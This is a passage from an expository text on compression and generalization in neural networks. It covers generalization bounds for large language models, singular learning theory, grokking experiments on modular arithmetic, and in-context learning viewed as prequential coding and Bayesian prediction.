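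Language models posed two further problems. Tokens in a document are not independent samples, and the loss on a single token has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2023) solved the first by treating each document as one sample, and the second by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the uniform part has a weight of 10% and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, no token's probability is below 0.1/50,000, so the loss on a token cannot exceed about 18.9 bits. The mixing adds at most about 0.15 bits to the loss on any token.

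A data set has far fewer documents than tokens, so the description of the model had to be very short. Lotfi and colleagues trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random procedure expanded into changes to the full set of weights. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including models with more than 800 million weights. A bound is non-vacuous here if it is better than the loss from uniform guessing, which is 15.6 bits per token for a vocabulary of 50,000. Larger models had better bounds, so the researchers concluded that these models are not simply better at repeating their training data. However, the models with these guarantees were compressed so severely that they wrote ungrammatical text.

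*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by counting tokens instead of documents. It obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, just by rounding the weights to between 2 and 4 bits each. At 2 bits per weight, the model takes 140 billion bits, or about 0.12 bits for each of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the data set.

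They also found that as compression became more severe, models lost memorised facts before they lost the ability to recognise structured patterns. This makes sense because a pattern can have a short description, whereas unrelated facts have to be stored one by one.

### How the bounds handle dependent tokens

A guarantee based on the number of tokens needs an argument that doesn't assume the tokens are independent. At each position in a text, a model fixed in advance has a loss on the actual next token. It also has an average loss, taken over what would happen if the source repeatedly redrew the next token after the same preceding text. Given that preceding text, the difference between the actual loss and the average loss is zero on average. This holds however strongly the tokens depend on one another, because the comparison keeps the preceding text fixed.

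The running total of these differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and martingale inequalities limit how far it is likely to stray from zero. The union bound, with an allowance for each model based on its code length, extends this result from one model fixed in advance to whichever model training produces.

The 2024 bound used an inequality that considers only the largest possible difference at each step. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) proved an inequality that also accounts for how much the losses typically vary. They estimated this variation by comparing each loss with the loss expected under the model's own probabilities. When the variation is small, the resulting bound is much tighter.

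They studied compute-optimal models, which get the lowest loss from a fixed computing budget. These have about 20 training tokens per weight, whatever their size. Let N be the number of weights, D the number of tokens, V the size of the vocabulary and b the number of bits per weight after rounding. The description length per token is then approximately

C = (N/D) × b × ln 2,

and the expected loss of the rounded, smoothed model is at most

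training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap,

where Σ measures the variation in loss, and the quantization gap is the increase in training loss caused by rounding. These losses are in nats, which use natural logarithms, so one nat is 1.44 bits. The bound has three main components: the number of weights per token (which, with the bits per weight, determines C), the loss variation and the quantization gap. Finzi and colleagues give typical sizes for 3-bit weights and a vocabulary of 50,000.

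| Term | What it pays for | Nats per token | Trend as models grow, at fixed b |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ln V | describing the weights | 1.22 | constant |
| √(2C) | smoothing the predictions | 0.47 | constant |
| Σ√C | variation in the loss | 0.03 | falls |
| Quantization gap | rounding the weights | 0.10 | falls |

The total is about 1.8 nats, so with a training loss of around 2 nats, the expected loss is at most 3.8, compared with about 11 for uniform guessing. Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public, after rounding the weights to 4 bits. The bound improved as the models grew. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because its weights did not round properly.

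The two terms that fall with size make up less than a tenth of the total in this example. For the gap to shrink substantially, larger models must need fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues estimated the information in the weights from the regret, which they calculated from the training curve. Their estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights. If weights and tokens both increase a hundredfold, the information increases only tenfold, and C falls by a factor of ten. But for the models they tested, the estimate was larger than the size of the rounded weights, and they predicted that it would fall below that size only at around 20 to 30 billion weights. Calculating the regret also doesn't provide an actual code for the model.

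*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) has since supplied a valid code. A student model generates many possible batches of training text, and a teacher model, which trains on real text, selects one. The sender transmits only the index of the selected batch. The receiver has the same starting student and the same random numbers, so it can regenerate that batch and make the same update to the student. When student and teacher nearly agree, the index can be very short. The sender would have to search through an impractical number of batches, but the bound requires only that the code exist, and calculating its length takes fairly little compute.

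For compute-optimal language models, this code takes about 1 bit per weight. With that figure and no quantization gap, the 1.8 nats in the typical example falls to about 0.7. Qiu and colleagues' bound is also tighter than one based on an idealised 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. Bits per weight fell steadily with model size, except among the smallest models, so the evidence that the guaranteed gap shrinks with scale no longer depends on a rough estimate. The claim that it shrinks towards zero in much larger models is still an extrapolation. The guarantee applies to the student, which imitates the teacher, and not to the teacher itself.

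The same code gives a plausible explanation of overfitting. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. Further passes reduced the training loss but lengthened the description enough to make the bound worse.

### Compressibility and singular learning theory

Rounding works because many slightly different sets of weights make almost the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how many such sets there are. The sets of weights near a trained network's own whose loss is at most ε higher form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is small, the region stays comparatively large, so a rough description of the weights is good enough.

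If a network has two weights, x and y, both zero after training, and the excess loss is x² + y², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is just x², the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2 and y needs no bits. In an ordinary statistical model with d weights, none redundant, λ is d/2, but for neural networks it can be much smaller.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected this theory to minimum description length. They proved that some two-part code for n samples is about λ log n longer than the code based on the true distribution. So λ replaces half the number of weights as the measure of a model's complexity. The proof assumes that the samples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, and neither assumption is realistic for a language model trained on text.

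They then tested the connection on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, saved at different stages of training. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. They estimated λ separately, by adding noise to the weights while pulling them towards low loss, and measuring how much the average loss rose. As training went on, the estimated λ increased and the models needed more values. For the models in their main comparison, a straight line fitted this relationship with R² = 0.98 over a large part of training (1 would be a perfect fit), though they left some early or late versions out of the fit. With other compression methods, such as splitting weight matrices into smaller factors, models with a higher λ also tended to be harder to compress, but the relationship was not always linear.

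The agreement is useful because nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, and the estimates are sensitive to the procedure's settings. It supports the idea that both measurements reflect how precisely training had to set the weights. It does not provide a new guarantee on these models' error. Watanabe's theory does relate λ to error on new data, but for Bayesian learning, which averages over many possible values of the weights instead of training a single set.

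### What the bounded error leaves out

Even the token-level guarantees don't cover performance on new documents, because new documents contain new passages. The guarantees limit the average loss only when the source produces the next token again after passages that occurred in the data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is still informative, since many different tokens can follow the same passage. In GPT-2 models of different sizes, their estimate of it had a correlation of about 0.98 with average accuracy on other tasks, which is good evidence that the quantity matters.

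The guarantee also doesn't cover text that the model writes. After a few generated tokens, the preceding text comes partly from the model rather than entirely from the source. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the difference in quality between generated and natural text may be more relevant. Assistants are even further from the guarantee's conditions, because their developers train them to do more than predict ordinary text. The 2024 bounds were looser for the chat versions of LLaMA than for the base models.

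A rule with a low average error can also fail seriously. Suppose that one email in 1,000 concerns a medical emergency, and a filter marks every such email as spam. If it labels all the others correctly, its error is 0.1%, well within the 0.7% limit for a 1,000-bit rule. The bound limits the rate of mistakes, regardless of their consequences. In a language model's average loss, a poor prediction of a dose in a medical text counts no more than an equally poor prediction of a comma.

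Accurate prediction can itself be harmful. If the source contains instructions for making a poison, a model with low loss on them gives high probability to the correct steps. The guarantee would mean that it also predicts such instructions well in new data from the same source.

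## Grokking: when a network replaces memorised answers with a shorter rule

The Occam bound applies to any short rule that fits the data, however the learner found it, so it doesn't explain why training would find one. A network with enough weights can also fit its training set by memorising the answers. In some small experiments, networks memorised the answers first and then, after much more training on the same data, began to answer unfamiliar questions correctly. Researchers call this grokking, and it lets them watch a network change from one solution to another and test whether the later one is shorter.

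### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number was shown as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not use its digits. The researchers trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

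Accuracy on the training half was close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the test half barely improved until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to get close to 100%. Test loss rose in the meantime, so anyone who stopped training at the usual point would have concluded that the network had overfitted.

The network took longer to generalize when it had less training data. On a table of ways to combine permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing one more percentage point increased the typical time by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other techniques. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, however, the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table.

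### The rule inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network adds two numbers by rotating around a circle on which the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced, 3.19 degrees apart. To add 100 and 50, it turns by 100 steps and then by 50 more. The total of 150 steps is one full turn of 113 steps plus 37, which gives the correct answer, 37. The network computes the combined turn with the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point where the turn ended, which is highest when the two coincide.

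On a single circle, the neighbouring answers score almost as well as the correct one, because the cosine of 3.19 degrees is 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. An answer off by 8 still scores 0.998 on the first circle, but if all five circles count equally, that answer totals about 1.4, against 5 for the correct one.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the output scores except the contributions of the five circles, and the loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the circles raised the loss considerably. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings changes which circuit a network learns for the same problem.

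Once they knew the mechanism, the researchers could track a gradual change during training that ordinary measures had not shown. They measured how well the network would do with only the five circles, and how badly it would do on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied more and more on the circles for those pairs, while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly only in the last stage, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers.

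### How many bits each solution takes

Each entry in the addition table takes about 6.8 bits (log₂ 113), so the full table takes roughly 87,000 bits. The 30% in the training set takes about 26,000. The rule, written in Python as (a+b)%113, takes nine characters, or 72 bits. With a modulus of 1,009, the table would take about 10 million bits, and the rule would need one more character.

The Occam bound guarantees, with 99% confidence, that a 72-bit rule that fits all the training pairs is wrong on at most 1.4% of the table. It gives no useful guarantee for a list of the training answers.

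The network, however, stores roughly 226,000 weights, not nine characters of Python. At 32 bits each, they take up over 7 million bits both before and after grokking. The training program doesn't count bits, so if training favours the shorter rule, it must do so through some other quantity that it acts on.

### Two circuits in competition

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that this quantity is the size of the weights. They suppose that the network contains one circuit (an internal mechanism) that memorises and another that applies the rule. Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so training can always reduce it a little by giving the correct answers higher scores. Higher scores usually require larger weights, which weight decay opposes. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights.

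Grokking then needs a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but takes longer to learn. The memorising circuit forms first and fits the training data. As the general circuit develops, training can lower the combined penalty by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. Varma and colleagues removed each condition in turn in a simulation. When the general circuit was less efficient, it never grew. When both circuits were learned at the same speed, the test loss fell with the training loss, without a delay.

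The theory can be tested by varying the amount of data. Each new example requires a change to the memorising circuit but not to the general one. If memorising took one unit of weight per 100 examples and the rule took 15 units in total, the two would need equal weight at 1,500 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size. It should not depend on the strength of weight decay, which penalises both circuits at the same rate.

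The first experiment tested the claim about efficiency. As the training set grew, networks that had learned random answers, and so could only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation rule did not.

A more surprising prediction was "ungrokking", in which a network loses a rule it has already learned. Researchers trained a network on the full table until it was perfect, then continued training it on a small subset that was still consistent with the rule. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to almost zero. The subset size at which this happened was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts.

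Near the critical size, neither circuit should have much advantage. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, 83% in one example. This result is consistent with the theory but does not follow from it. The theory also does not explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn, or why the delay grows so steeply as data becomes scarce.

These experiments are strong evidence about the size of a network's weights, which is different from the length of the code needed to describe them. Doubling every weight doubles their total size but adds only a very short instruction, "multiply everything by two", to the description. A more direct test of the compression view has to measure how far the trained network can be compressed.

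### Measuring the network's complexity

Compressing a network's weights directly reveals very little, because they start as random numbers and much of that randomness remains after training. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) therefore discarded detail before compressing. They looked for the smallest file describing a network whose loss was within a fixed tolerance of the original's.

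The procedure first replaces each table of weights with an approximation built from a few rows and columns. A table of 100 by 100 weights contains 10,000 numbers, but an approximation from five row-and-column pairs needs 1,000. The procedure then rounds the numbers to evenly spaced values and compresses them with bzip2, a standard file compressor. A search program tries different degrees of approximation and rounding and keeps the smallest file that stays within the tolerance. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods. The file size plus the fixed length of the decompression program is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplified network.

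DeMoss and colleagues applied this to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to generalize. Networks trained without regularization (any added pressure towards simple solutions, such as weight decay) also became complex, but they stayed that way and never generalized. The rise and fall appeared at several tolerances.

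The compression view predicts this fall in complexity, but the result depends on the choice of networks and compressor. The main results come from networks that DeMoss and colleagues trained with noise in the weights and a penalty on weight tables that are hard to approximate. Both encourage the kinds of simplicity that their compressor exploits, so some fall in complexity was to be expected. When they used rounding without the approximation step, the pattern no longer appeared for addition and subtraction in networks with ordinary weight decay. The rounding method may have missed a real simplification.

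The networks also still took far more bits to describe than the rule. With about 2,550 training pairs for addition, the earlier formula for imperfect rules gives an error limit below 100% only if the network fits into about 7,400 bits, less than a kilobyte. None of the networks was small enough for a useful guarantee, although the best answered every test question correctly.

In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) measure a network's complexity by estimating how many linear functions it combines, rather than by compressing a file. They call this estimate the linear mapping number. Within a small region of possible inputs, a network often behaves like a linear function, whose output changes in a straight line as the input does. To test for this, they move in a straight line from one input to another and check how straight the path of the output is. Repeating this for many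 pairs shows which inputs share a linear function, and so roughly how many functions there are.

This number decreased between memorisation and generalization in networks that learned addition modulo 31, the combination of permutations, or the bitwise operation XOR. It followed the test loss more closely than the size of the weights did. Another advantage is that it always equals 1 for a purely linear network, however large the weights.

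XOR was an exception. After the network had generalized, the number rose again, from about 15 to about 20, and then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between treating three and four cases for each of the five digits. If so, two general solutions of different complexity were available, and training moved towards the more complex one for a while.

The linear mapping number is not a code length, because one can't reconstruct a network from it, so it can't replace L(M) in the minimum description length formula. It also depends on the layer examined, and only the first hidden layer showed the change clearly. But like DeMoss and colleagues' very different measure, it indicates that networks become simpler as they start to generalize on these tasks.

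### Grokking without pressure to simplify

Power and colleagues used no weight decay for the run that took nearly a million steps, so Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, itself favours efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does, which would also explain the longer wait. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without regularization, but were trained for only 40,000 steps. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked without weight decay while their weights grew. Grokking therefore does not require shrinking weights, though a description of the network can still become shorter while its weights grow.

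Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to how fast a network learns features, the quantities its layers compute from the input. Features start out more or less random. In "lazy" training, they hardly change, and the network fits the data by combining them in new ways. In "rich" training, the features change to suit the task. If the initial features suit the task badly, the lazy solution can fit the training data but fail on new data, and the test loss falls only when the features change.

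They showed this with a quadratic function of D inputs. The number of examples needed grows like D² in lazy training but only like D in rich training. With 100 inputs, that is on the order of 10,000 examples versus 100. Between these amounts, a network can generalize only after its features change. Their network grokked in this range with plain gradient descent and no regularization, while its weights grew. They could lengthen or remove the delay by changing one number that scales the network's output and controls how lazy the training is. The same adjustment removed grokking from Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

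This is strong evidence because it comes from an intervention rather than a correlation. It also suggests why Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, could produce grokking with images, language and molecules, and remove it from arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues think large initial weights delay generalization because they make training lazy. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a similar move from lazy to rich training, but states that grokking is not known to occur in regression (predicting a quantity rather than a category) without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues' quadratic task appears to be a counterexample.

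The features that networks learn in rich training may still be simpler than the ones they replace, but on the lazy-to-rich account, a pressure to simplify does not cause the delay. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a system that has no neural network and no gradient descent. The system fits the training data exactly with a kernel machine, which predicts from a new case's similarity to the training cases. It then identifies which changes to the input affect its predictions most, gives those changes more weight in the similarity measure, and fits the data again.

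On arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero at every round, but test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds before rising rapidly to 100%. The importance weights settled into blocks in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. This gave the result a shorter description in one respect, since 61 numbers determine all 3,721 entries in a block. Nothing in the procedure penalised complexity, so this simplicity was a by-product of learning useful features.

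By contrast, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found that two other simple models, linear regression and Gaussian processes (a statistical method for fitting curves), grokked only with a penalty on complexity. The linear case was quite contrived, with two training points and initial weights that favoured irrelevant inputs.

Even a sharp jump in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model has found a new rule. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) proved in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* that linear networks learning linear tasks can grok, and that the jump can come from the accuracy measure. If an answer counts as correct once its error falls below some threshold, a steady decline in error can produce a sudden rise in accuracy. So although compression describes what changed in the best-studied arithmetic networks, it does not explain every case of late generalization.

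### Whether language models grok in pretraining

Grokking usually requires many passes through a small data set. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on new five-digit sums at every step, the training and test losses fell together, but the network grokked when they trained it on only 700 sums. With a modulus of 401, training on 30% of the modular arithmetic table was enough for the network to generalize immediately. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also found that the range of network sizes that grok reliably narrows as the modulus grows. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, none of the network sizes tested showed delayed generalization in every one of its ten runs.

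Pretraining uses far more text and repeats little of it, so a delay across the whole model is unlikely. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found no such delay, but it did find what it calls local grokking, in which a model memorised different groups of training texts at different times and scores on related benchmarks jumped later, after the training loss had levelled off. This shows that a model can improve on particular tasks while its loss stays flat. But Levi and colleagues' warning applies, because benchmarks often count answers only as right or wrong. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar delay in grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point.

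A language model also can't memorise all of its training text. The compute-optimal models described earlier have about 20 training tokens per weight. At a loss of 3 bits per token, the model fails to predict about 60 bits of text per weight, which is more than a 32-bit weight could hold. Morris and colleagues proposed in 2026 that models mainly memorise until they reach their capacity and only then begin to generalize.

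Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott dispute this in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026). They invented a language of 60 words in six categories, whose grammar allows two million sentences, and trained small transformers on half of them. A model needs 35.4 bits per sentence if it guesses at random, and 20.9 if it knows the grammar perfectly but not which sentences were in the training set. It can get below 20.9 only by remembering particular sentences.

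At first, the code lengths of training and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits. Later, in the larger models, code lengths fell below that figure for training sentences but rose for unseen ones, which is the reverse of grokking. Memorising could save at most one bit per training sentence, since it only narrows two million possibilities to one million. Training still moved the largest model towards memorising, even though this made the codes for unseen sentences much longer, because the loss did not include those sentences and there was no weight decay. The smallest model stayed close to 20.9 bits, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to store the training sentences.

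The result counts against the idea that a network must memorise before it learns a rule, at least when the data are plentiful and have a strong pattern. It does not settle the order for real text, which mixes grammar with facts that a model can only memorise.

*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* suggests that memorization and compression alternate during pretraining. It tracks the entropy of a model's internal representations, which is roughly how varied they are. Changes that reduced the prediction loss sometimes reduced this entropy and sometimes increased it. A training method that switches between the two phases halved the entropy in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and reduced its cross-entropy loss by 4.8%. This is some evidence that compressing representations helps prediction. But DeMoss and colleagues measured the code length of the weights, which is a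 different quantity, so these cycles are not smaller repetitions of the change they found.

### Late changes and goals

Grokking shows that a flat training loss doesn't mean a model's behaviour has settled. Nanda and colleagues could see the change developing only because they had already worked out the final rule, and even then they had no general way to predict when the sudden shift would happen. Large language models may change less abruptly. Varma and colleagues attribute the sharp transition to a lack of intermediate circuits between the memorising and general ones, whereas a language model combines many circuits that differ in how efficient they are and how quickly they are learned.

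The networks in these experiments had no opportunity to pursue goals, because each question had one correct answer and the answer given did not affect the next question. The test questions came from the same table as the training questions. So the experiments do not show whether training would produce goals, or whether a model's goals might change late in training.

The modular arithmetic results also don't support the view that compression rules out goals. Of the two chess programs described earlier, one stores a table of past games that grows with every game, while the other searches for good moves and stays the same length. With enough games, the search program could give the shorter total description, as the rule for addition does. We can't learn from modular arithmetic whether training a network on text leads to anything like that search.

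## In-context learning as compression of the prompt

Language models can also learn without any change to their weights. If a prompt gives the French for "dog", "bread" and "moon" and ends with the word "house", a capable model continues with "maison", because the examples make the task clear. This improvement from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. It also let Chinchilla compress photographs after training mainly on text. Pretraining rewards in-context learning directly, for reasons that follow from the prequential code.

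### From next-token loss to a learning procedure

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues derive the link in *In-context learning and Occam's razor*. They start from the two-part description length of the MDL principle. No learner can minimize it directly if the model's length is its Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable.

The prequential code avoids the problem because its length depends only on the losses on successive examples. Suppose two learners both start at 1 bit per example and drop to 0.1 bits, one after 4 examples and the other after 12. On a data set of 20 examples, the fast learner needs 5.6 bits in total and the slow one 12.8. Simple patterns usually take fewer examples to learn, so a learner that favours simple explanations tends to have a shorter code when the data follow a simple pattern.

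The next step is to search for the learning procedure that gives the shortest average code over many data sets. With only one data set, the search could produce a procedure that simply has the data built in.

Pretraining already carries out this search. The network's weights serve as the learning procedure, and its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from the prompt, encode the model fitted to the examples so far. The loss on the next example is the fitted model's loss on an unseen item, and the sum of these losses over the sequence is exactly the prequential code length. Training reduces this sum over many sequences, so it selects weights that find short explanations from few examples.

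The length of the learning procedure also counts toward the total. Gradient descent is a short program, but a trained transformer has millions or billions of weights, and describing them takes far more bits than could be saved on one prompt. The argument therefore works only if that description is shared across many tasks. It also establishes only what quantity training reduces, not how far training reduces it or how short the code will be for a new kind of task.

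### How close trained networks come

To test the theory, Elmoznino and colleagues trained small networks on thousands of artificial tasks, such as fitting straight lines and sums of sine waves. The hardest kind was based on the game Mastermind. Each of these tasks had a hidden eight-digit code, and each example was a random guess with two scores: how many digits were right and in the right place, and how many were right regardless of place. The network had to predict the scores of a new guess.

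One experiment compared ordinary training with a control in which the question always repeated an example from the prompt. Both networks had to summarise the prompt in a short list of numbers before seeing the question, so the control network couldn't simply copy the answer. The control was therefore trained to fit the examples it had seen, but not to predict new ones. The two networks did equally well with long prompts. With short prompts, the ordinary network made smaller errors on new examples, and on harder tasks this advantage persisted at longer prompt lengths. Given 15 noisy points from a simple curve, the control network fitted a needlessly wiggly curve that passed near the points, while the ordinary network stayed close to the true curve. Only the choice of question differed between the two, so this is good evidence that training to predict unseen items favours simpler explanations.

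The theory also implies that early predictions matter, because a fast learner saves most of its bits on them. Networks trained to predict only the second half of each sequence did worse on short prompts and no differently on long ones.

The networks still fell short of the ideal. They beat a new network trained by gradient descent on each data set when there were few examples, but with many examples the new network matched them, and on Mastermind it did better. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that an in-context learner gets only one pass through its layers, whereas gradient descent can run for weeks. The in-context learner also has to store what it learns in its activations, which are far fewer than its weights. Performance also depended on the network's design, and no design was best on every task.

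GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did badly on Mastermind even with the rules in the prompt. Its prediction losses were higher than those of both a small network trained on the game and a baseline that only counted how often each score had appeared, so broad pretraining did not guarantee a short code for an unfamiliar task. But GPT-4o had been post-trained, which can distort a model's probabilities, and the result may not hold for newer models.

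### The Bayesian account

In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed another explanation, that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference (recounted in Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, 2026). On this view, each training document comes from one of many hidden sources, and the model uses the text so far to work out which source is likely.

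Suppose that half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. Before any flips, the best prediction for heads is 50%. After one head, the probability that the first coin is in use rises to 90%, so the best prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After two heads it is 89%. In general, the prediction is

P(next | text so far) = Σ P(source | text so far) × P(next | source, text so far),

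where the sum runs over all the sources. No other predictor has a lower average loss on such data. A network that is flexible enough, and that training brings to the lowest possible loss, must therefore make these predictions, with its weights fixed. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, accordingly argue that in-context learning is a predictable result of pretraining rather than an exotic surprise, and that how well a model does it on any task depends on the mix of tasks in its training data.

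This kind of learning adds little to the code length. If a source supplies a fraction w of the training sequences, the Bayesian predictor needs at most log₂(1/w) bits more to encode a sequence from that source than a predictor given the source from the start. This limit is 1 bit for one of the two coins and about 10 bits for one of a thousand equally common sources, regardless of the sequence's length.

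Experiments support this in cases where researchers can calculate the ideal predictions. Genewein and colleagues describe networks trained on flips of coins with many different biases. The networks' predictions matched the exact Bayesian ones, and their internal states tracked the numbers of heads and tails. If every bias is equally common, the ideal predictor is Laplace's rule, the same learner that encoded 15 heads in 4 bits.

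### Training towards a universal predictor

If a network learns to predict whatever mixture it trains on, a broad enough mixture should give a very general predictor. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is the extreme case. It treats every program as a possible source of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Its squared prediction errors, summed over an endless sequence, total at most K ln 2 on average, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. For a 1,000-bit program this limit is about 693. Because the total is finite, the errors must approach zero as the sequence continues.

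Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks towards this ideal. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and used the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long, as training sequences. Most random programs do nothing interesting, but drawing the instructions from a less uniform distribution raised the yield of interesting ones 137-fold. They also proved that the ideal predictor remains universal under such changes. They trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward.

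No one can compute Solomonoff's predictions, so the paper compares the networks with a looser standard, the number of bits needed to specify each program after removing its useless instructions. On average, all the networks needed fewer bits than this to encode the programs' outputs, without access to the programs, and larger networks did better. Transformers trained on this data also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string.

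The clearest result came from a narrower kind of data, in which the chance of each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The exact Bayesian predictor can be computed for this data, and the largest transformer matched it almost perfectly, but only on sequences of the training length, 256 symbols. At 1,024 symbols the transformers failed, while the exact method would still have worked.

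So networks can learn Bayesian prediction over a limited family of sources, but it is much less certain that they can learn it over all programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that low cross-entropy does not show that a model weights explanations by program length, since a model can also compress well by exploiting statistical regularities. Grau-Moya and colleagues themselves say they cannot guarantee universality.

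A network that predicts almost as well as the ideal mixture on average can still predict badly on rare tasks. Suppose it needs an average of 0.01 more bits per sequence than the ideal mixture, and one sequence in a million comes from an unusual task. If the whole shortfall falls on that task, the network needs 10,000 extra bits for each of its sequences, whereas the ideal mixture needs at most 20 more than a predictor that was given the task. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, proved that a shortfall this large is possible. They took a good predictor and replaced its predictions with 50/50 predictions after an opening that is rare in training but always occurs in the unusual task. Real networks may not concentrate their errors like this, but a good average loss doesn't rule it out. If the task made up 1% of the training data, the same average shortfall could add only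 a few bits to each of its sequences.

The choice of programming language also becomes more important. For the exact predictor, switching languages adds at most a constant number of bits, c. In Li and Teng's guarantee for approximate predictors, switching can multiply the effect of the shortfall by 4^c. If c is only 100 bits, this factor is about 10^60.

### General rules and remembered tasks

A Bayesian predictor trained on a limited set of tasks should treat every new prompt as an example of one of them. Suppose the prompt contains 100 flips of an unfamiliar coin, 70 of them heads. A network trained only on coins that land heads 90% or 10% of the time should assign almost all its probability to the 90% coin, and so predict heads with 90% probability. Laplace's rule gives a much better answer, about 70%.

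In 2023, Raventós and colleagues found that transformers can learn a more general method than the one that is optimal for their training data. Each training task was a linear regression problem, in which the transformer had to predict a number from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights differed between tasks. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved as if they were choosing among remembered tasks. Those trained on enough different tasks used a standard regression method that also works for new tasks. Raventós and colleagues called this non-Bayesian, because a Bayesian learner whose expectations matched the training set would have used the remembered tasks.

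Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade between loss and complexity. The remembering method has the lower training loss, but its description must list the tasks, so it gets longer as tasks are added. The general method has a description of fixed length. After N training steps, their formula for the log odds in favour of remembering is

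γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2.

Here ΔL is the amount by which remembering reduces the average loss, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of the remembering and general methods. The researchers estimated the complexities by compressing the code and data for each method with ordinary file compressors. The constants α, β and γ depend on the network and the kind of task. The predicted output is an average of the two methods' predictions, weighted by these odds.

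This closely resembles a two-part code, except that the evidence gets less than its full weight, because N^(1−α) grows more slowly than N. If α were 1/2, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training time before the model switched to remembering.

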